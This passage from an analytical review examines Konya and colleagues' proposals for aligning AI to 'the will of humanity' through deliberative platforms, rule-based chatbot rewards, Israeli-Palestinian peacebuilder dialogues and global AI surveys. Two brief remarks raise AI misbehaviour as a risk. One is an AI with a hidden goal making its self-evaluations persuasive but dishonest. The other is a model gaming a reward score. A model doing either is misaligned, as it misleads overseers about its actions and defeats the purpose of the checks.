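Better AI can already improve deliberative software. Remesh was using GPT-4 to write prompts and summarise results within months of its release. Konya and colleagues call this "weak symbiotic improvement" because nothing guarantees that the software will keep up with the AI it helps to govern.

In the strong form, the AI being aligned would also predict the effects of its own actions, extend the will matrix and judge how well the two match. Any gain in its general ability should then also improve its alignment. The authors describe this as "rational conjecture" that needs experiments. The AI would be evaluating its own actions, which is a serious difficulty. If it had a blind spot about some kind of harm, it would probably miss that harm both when choosing an action and when predicting the effects. And an AI that had learned to pursue some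 other goal could use its greater skill to make its predictions more convincing without making them more honest.

### Three mandates

The paper ends with three "mandates for action". The first is to produce a continuous, public record of humanity's will that nearly everyone would accept as legitimate. An international organisation would run it, with its own endowment so that no government or funder could threaten its income. AI would write varied prompts, and local teams would recruit people in every country, including people without internet access. Anyone could download the data.

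The second mandate is to build deliberative technology into governments and large companies. Konya and colleagues expect resistance from people who would lose power, so they advise persuading politicians that the technology will help them win re-election and companies that it will raise profits.

The third is to ensure that the most powerful AI systems follow humanity's will. One option is a tax $T = RM$, where $R$ is an AI system's revenue and $M$ is its measured misalignment, from 0 to 1. The tax on a system that earned $10 billion and scored 0.3 would be $3 billion. Because the tax falls on revenue, a company that spends 80% of its revenue on costs would make a loss at any score above 0.2. Companies would fight over how to measure $M$ because so much money would depend on it. Another option is a licence, which a developer would lose if its system fell below a required level of alignment.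 The authors admit that licences could favour large companies, and that neither measure would reliably restrain states or open-source projects. They therefore also propose winning the race to superhuman AI with an aligned system, and holding a worldwide deliberation on AI policy.

Ovadya objected to some of this in a statement that the paper includes as an appendix. He supported its main aims but thought that talk of "winning the AI race" might be counterproductive.

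The authors suggest spending $10 billion to $100 billion a year on the mandates. They estimate that humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, of which 5 serve its will. They then apply a business ratio, saying companies spend $1 on market research for every $50 they spend acting on a decision. The budget is little more than a guess, because the 5 terawatts come from assumed percentages, such as 60% for liberal democracies and 15% for electoral autocracies.

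### The missing rule for combining wills

Once the matrix is full, someone still has to turn many people's wills into one decision. Suppose three people rate two futures.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Future B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An AI that maximises the average picks A, while one that follows a max-min rule picks B. Both have complete information about what everyone wants, and either choice could be described as serving the will of the group.

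Konya and colleagues take no position on which rule is right and admit that some readers may find this unsatisfactory. They hope that defining the matrix precisely will help others find an answer. Their worked example of an AI choosing between two outputs uses a simple average, whereas the policy experiment used max-min agreement. Their proof that a vote for an item makes the matching output more likely, as their definition of will requires, also uses the average. Under max-min, a vote in favour changes the result only if it comes from whoever agrees least.

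Averaging also assumes that a rating of 0.9 means the same thing to everyone, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. If person 3 changes her rating of A from −0.6 to −1, A's average drops to 0.27 and B wins.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single collective will to discover. In their example, four voters rank three candidates a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a has the most first places, but b wins by 9 points to 8 if a first place earns two points and a second place one. They would use the output of such tools as a compass to help a society think, never as a binding decision. They also warn that anyone who claimed to have a perfect record of what the people want could use it to silence opponents. This risk applies particularly to the first mandate, since a "universally legitimate" record would be hard to argue with.

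Elections have the same mathematical problem, and countries deal with it by settling on a rule in advance. Humanity could do the same, but it would have to agree on the rule before an AI began acting on the results. The argument that humanity should choose its own future doesn't determine which rule to use.

### Minorities and mistaken beliefs

Averaging lets the majority outvote person 3 on anything, including her home or her religion. The definition of will doesn't protect her, because it counts every part of every person's will, so a wish to harm a minority also goes into the table. Konya and colleagues think it "ethically dubious" to leave any part out at the start.

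Max-min would protect her, but among 8 billion people somebody will strongly oppose almost any future. Applying the rule to groups avoids giving each person a veto, but it can favour statements that hardly anyone supports. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. Members of each party agree with one another, and the two parties have no opinions in common, except for a couple shared by one Republican and one Democrat. Max-min ranks those opinions, with 1% support in each party, above opinions with 100% support in one party and none in the other.

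Constitutions usually protect minorities by guaranteeing some rights that an ordinary vote cannot remove. An AI could have similar limits that no score could override. The authors would then have to accept that the will of humanity is only part of the target, unless people had first chosen the limits themselves.

Mistaken beliefs raise a different difficulty. In the paper's example, someone opposes nuclear reactors because they believe reactors cause cancer. Their opposition is only a means to their ultimate aim, which is for people not to die painfully. Konya and colleagues would prioritize ultimate aims and well-informed views. A chatbot could keep asking people why they want something until it reached an aim they held for its own sake. The authors concede that the matrix probably can't represent how means and ends connect, and that a more complex structure may be necessary.

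It is less clear who may declare a belief mistaken. A system that discounts votes against reactors overrides the voluntary actions that were supposed to reveal people's will. Yudkowsky has a sensible rule for people helping one another, which is not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Konya and colleagues suggest letting participants see the votes the model has predicted for them, which could serve the same purpose. But checking a prediction takes about as long as voting, so people could check only a tiny fraction of these predictions.

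### Lasting groups and one-off samples

The matrix has rows only for individual people, not for parties, unions or churches. Yet people form many of their political views in such groups. The groups also bargain with one another, hold leaders to their promises and persuade members to accept a compromise, which a sample of strangers can't do. Defeated groups keep to the rules partly because they expect another chance to win. A few hundred people who deliberate online for an hour and then disperse can state a view, but they can't make an AI company respect it.

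In partial reply, Konya and colleagues want to record people's will continuously and build the results into existing institutions, where parties and elections would continue. They also sketch an ideal government for a Mars colony, in which citizens make laws through deliberative software and can dismiss the officials who take urgent decisions. The nearest equivalent for AI is the licence, which would give the power of dismissal to a regulator.

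Ovadya raised a related concern in his statement: the phrase "will of humanity signal" might suggest that a poll-like measurement was enough, without the context that a deliberative and democratic process provides. Continuous measurement makes a lack of context more likely, because people who vote on a stream of items have less time to learn about each one than the participants in Konya's policy experiment had.

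## Tests and applications since 2024: chatbots, peacebuilders and public dialogues on AI

In the 2023 theory, people judge possible futures and an AI predicts which actions would lead to them. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had human experts make the predictions instead, and tested this approach on chatbot answers about mental health.

### Aims from the public, rules from experts

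Their example is Alice, a member of the public who rates chatbot answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the answers she thinks will help. But she has no medical training and may choose an answer that makes things worse. Her ratings combine what she wants with a guess about how to get it, and a chatbot trained on them learns both.

The paper writes person $h$'s rating of answer $a$ as

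$$\phi(h,a) = \sum_f \phi(h,f)\,\Delta p_h(f \mid a)$$

Here $\phi(h,f)$ is how well a future $f$ matches what the person wants, and $\Delta p_h(f \mid a)$ is how much the person believes the answer $a$ changes the probability of that future. Suppose Alice and a second rater both value survival at 1 and death at 0. Alice believes that mentioning a helpline raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, while the other rater believes it lowers that chance by 10 points. Their ratings are 0.1 and −0.1, which average to zero, so they appear to disagree about values although they want the same thing. Konya and his co-authors would ask both of them only about outcomes and replace their predictions with the best one available, which for now comes from experts.

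The public contributes normative objectives, which list outcomes to bring about, outcomes to avoid, and values to respect along the way. The experts then write rules about observable behaviour. One objective for high-risk conversations was "The user avoids impulsive actions". A matching rule barred the chatbot from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner.

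The team worked with about 600 members of the US public and seven mental-health experts on three kinds of prompt: general information, non-urgent problems, and situations with a high risk of harm. In a first dialogue, about 300 people wrote more than 1,000 statements. Around ten people voted on each statement, and Remesh predicted the other votes. GPT-4 turned statements with max-min agreement above about 50% into draft objectives, which the experts reworded. About 300 people then voted on the reworded objectives. Support for each set as a whole was 96–98%, and 92–96% in the least favourable demographic group.

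### Why support was so high

Konya and colleagues compare these figures with 76% support for a mental-health policy made with the 2023 process (not one of the three policies in the 2023 paper). They suspect that support rose because they had separated aims from predictions. Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone would object to compassion, or to a user gaining "a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis". Konya and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies".

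The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because support would be higher under either one. A better test would use objectives that need no predictions but still force a choice, such as whether a chatbot should put a user's safety above their privacy when the user is in danger. Near-unanimous support for such objectives would be much more impressive.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in a Google DeepMind study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They had AI agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied by general policy text that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Outcomes varied more when the researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. Language models may be more agreeable than people,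 so this is only weak evidence about the US public. Still, a budget is a simple way to make participants choose, and Konya's team could have used one.

His participants ranked the objectives, but the team used the ranking only to order the final list and counted every objective equally when it scored chatbot answers. The sample was also unusually positive about AI. In it, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a Pew survey, and 19% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in the survey. This enthusiasm may matter less for objectives about a user's health than for rules that restrict AI.

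### Turning the rules into a reward

The experts settled on between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of prompt, some based on drafts by GPT-4. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. If four out of five experts expect a rule to help and one expects it to hurt, the rule scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for that objective. A rule's weight $w_r$ is its average score across all objectives.

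To evaluate an answer, GPT-4o gives it a score $s_r$ for each rule, from 1 if the answer follows the rule to −1 if it breaks it. The rule-based reward is the weighted average:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Suppose a chatbot has two rules: mention a helpline, weighted 0.6, and avoid jargon, weighted 0.2. An answer that gives the helpline number in dense medical language scores 1 on the first rule and −1 on the second, so its reward is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

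Mental-health experts rated how well 65 chatbot answers served the objectives, and the team compared these ratings with the reward. The Pearson correlation was 0.841 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. With 65 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.90. The team also reports an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the experts rated positively gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen answer they rated negatively.

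These are strong results for a simple formula, but it's less clear what produced them. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only to 0.833, so the experts' detailed judgements about each rule added very little. The team also didn't test how well GPT-4o could rate the answers directly against the objectives, without any rules, though it lists this as an option for future work. If that worked equally well, the rules would still make the reward easier to inspect, but not more accurate.

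The paper doesn't describe a separate panel for judging the answers. If the experts who wrote the rules also rated the 65 answers, the correlation partly measures how well GPT-4o applied those experts' opinions. The test would have been fairer if the rules and the ratings had come from experts at different clinics. Even then, the benchmark would still be the experts' prediction, because nobody measured whether the answers helped users.

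The team suggests using the reward to create training data, to block answers that score too low, or to check a model before release, but it did not train a model on the reward in this study. Training would be a harder test than rating existing answers, because models trained to maximise a score often raise it in ways their designers didn't want. For example, a chatbot might follow every rule about acknowledging distress and still give poor advice.

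### Dialogues among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, Konya's team used much the same process with people on opposite sides of a war. The team partnered with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding organisations. Konya and colleagues published the results in 2025.

Few people believed that a joint conversation could succeed so soon after the attack of 7 October 2023, so the organisers began with separate ones. The team estimated that at least 70 people took part in the dialogue for Israeli Jews, 28 in the one for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 13 in the one for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Participants named "red lines", things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli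 Jews independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

Israeli Jews also refused to accept any justification of the 7 October attack. When facilitators from both sides reviewed this, some feared it would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. Talking in a small group, without help from an algorithm, they agreed that calling the attack morally right was unacceptable but explaining its causes was not. This distinction gave people a way to discuss the attack in the joint dialogue.

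About 138 people joined that dialogue, in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with machine translation of each statement as it came in. The team looked for common ground with max-min agreement and with a second method, which the social network X uses to select its Community Notes. The second method approximates the vote of person $p$ on statement $s$ as

$$v(s,p) \approx \mu + i_p + i_s + f_p \cdot f_s$$

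The term $\mu$ represents how readily people in general agree with statements, and $i_p$ represents how readily this person does. The product $f_p \cdot f_s$ is large when the person and the statement lean the same way on the main dispute. The remaining term, $i_s$, represents the statement's appeal to people regardless of their side. The team kept statements that did well on either measure, so a wrong prediction about one small group could no longer exclude a good statement.

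GPT-4 condensed these into short collective statements, which representatives of each side reviewed. Participants then voted on every statement, so the final results contain no predicted votes. This removes one of the main doubts about the method, but it requires people to come back for another vote.

Israeli Jews cast 50 of the 71 complete ballots on the published statements, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza cast 14, and Palestinian citizens of Israel cast seven. To stop the largest group from deciding the outcome, the team used max-min agreement and two ranking measures that average the three groups' results. One measure gives a statement one point for a first place, half a point for a second place, a third of a point for a third place, and so on. The other repeatedly eliminates the statement with the lowest average share of first places. Under both ranking measures, one Palestinian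 citizen of Israel had about seven times the influence of one Israeli Jew.

Five demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region won at least 84%. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first. The percentages are less precise than they look, because in a group of seven one dissenter lowers agreement to 86%, so the demands could reach 90% only if all seven agreed.

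All the participants had also chosen to work as peacebuilders before they were invited. Konya and colleagues warn against treating the results as the views of Israelis or Palestinians in general. They compare the level of agreement with that in citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations usually win 60% to 95% support. But the comparison favors the dialogues, because assemblies usually draw ordinary citizens by lot.

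The authors also think that bridging naturally favors bland statements, such as "Recognize both sides' trauma", because people from different groups agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. A proposed international fund for a long-term solution had 93% agreement, but the demand leaves open who would pay and what the solution would be. However, at least 92% of each group also wanted everyone in the region to demand an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion, which is a contentious position in Israel. To reduce the bias, the authors suggest measuring how concrete each statement is and using that in the ranking.

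The team published only selected results, and no separate figures for each side, because it feared someone might use them to stir up division. This is a sensible precaution in a war, but it means outsiders can't tell how many statements failed or which subjects divided the groups. Participants valued being able to write anonymously. Some had the same complaint as Muna Luqman in Yemen four years earlier: "Everything is so fast. It's hard to think." One wanted people to see each other's faces.

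### From peacebuilders to the public (2025 and 2026)

ALLMEP continued the work with Remesh as AI Pulse, a series of dialogues and polls for which Konya recorded a tutorial. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* lists studies of the Israeli public from early 2025 on subjects such as security and regional normalisation. The Paris Peace Forum published ALLMEP's plan to start a parallel process in June 2025 with the first online panel of the Palestinian public, which ALLMEP had built with Remesh. Konya and colleagues had identified the lack of such a panel as an obstacle to extending the dialogues beyond peacebuilders.

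Also in June 2025, about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders took part in a dialogue and a follow-up poll before a conference in Paris on the two-state solution. ALLMEP combined their ideas with more than 80 reports and gave the material to eight working groups, whose chairs presented proposals by video to representatives in New York. Participants' ideas could therefore reach diplomats, but with so many other sources, it would be hard to trace any proposal back to the dialogue.

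That September, AI Pulse surveyed Israelis, Palestinians and Americans. ALLMEP reports that support for a regional agreement including a Palestinian state far outweighed support for annexation or prolonged conflict. The result suits ALLMEP, which campaigns for peace, but studies of the wider public are a better guide to opinion than dialogues among peacebuilders.

In January 2026, Konya presented the 2024 dialogues to public opinion researchers, according to *Webinar*, an announcement by the World Association for Public Opinion Research. He also works with the AI & Democracy Foundation, which lists him on its team under Aviv Ovadya, his co-author since 2022.

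### Asking the world about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has used Remesh for regular dialogues about AI. Its first projects, in 2023, were separate from Konya's. Its *Alignment Assemblies* describes consultations with partners including OpenAI, Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons. With Anthropic, the project had about 1,000 Americans help write a constitution, or list of principles, for training a model. The account mentions neither Konya nor Remesh. Konya's known links to the organisation at the time were through co-authors: Flynn Devine on the 2023 paper about the will of humanity, and later Divya Siddarth on the review of digital public squares.

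In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya and colleagues discuss the constitution as work done by others and criticise the general approach. When a language model applies a vague principle, such as choosing the response with the most good qualities, it makes some of the value judgements that the public was supposed to make. The criticism is fair, but the Anthropic project did train a model on public input.

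Remesh's own involvement began with Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of the year, *2024*, reports a pilot in which 1,200 people in 68 countries answered 40 questions in eight languages. It puts the cost at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of traditional methods, such as a deliberative poll ($1 million to $2 million) or a global assembly (more than $10 million).

More than 75% of participants preferred international coordination on AI to separate national approaches. A similar share said they would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to prevent any single actor from dominating AI, but this sacrifice was hypothetical, so the second figure needs caution. Views on preserving cultures differed by 15% or more between richer and poorer regions, which an overall average would have hidden.

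In 2025 the project held a dialogue every two months with about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries. According to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study published by the recruitment company Prolific, the Collective Intelligence Project designed the questions and Prolific found the participants. Remesh hosted the half-hour sessions, translated answers among seven languages, and ranked them by predicted agreement. The project credits Remesh as a partner but does not name Konya, so he appears to have contributed the platform and the method behind it, not the questions or the analysis.

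In the first three rounds, 58% of participants trusted their AI chatbot and 30% trusted their elected representatives. About half used AI daily by choice, and 71% felt it had already improved their lives. Nearly half used it for emotional support every week, though 55% were concerned about people forming intimate connections with AI.

Prolific calls the sample globally representative because each region's share of participants matches its share of the world's population. Within a region, however, the participants are people who sign up for paid online studies, and where few were available, Prolific accepted them from any country, first come, first served. These participants probably use AI more than their neighbours do, so the figures for daily use and emotional support may be much too high. Regional results are also imprecise. Banks gives Southeast Asia's share as 8.5%, or 85 people in a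 round, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Global Dialogues resembles the continuous public record of humanity's will that Konya and his co-authors called for in 2023. It repeats some questions to track changes over time, and anyone can download the data. But it has no equivalent of the draft, expert revision and final vote in Konya's policy experiment, so someone else must turn the opinions it collects into a decision.

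The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* invites companies and governments to submit questions or to become a "committed audience" by promising to take the public's answers into account. In 2025 the organisation also ran a competition for tools and analyses based on the data. According to OpenAI's *Democratizing AI*, an invitation to the event announcing the winners, more than 400 people from over 30 countries registered. Banks says that AI laboratories use the data to test whether their models match public values, but he doesn't name a laboratory or give an example of a model that changed as a result.
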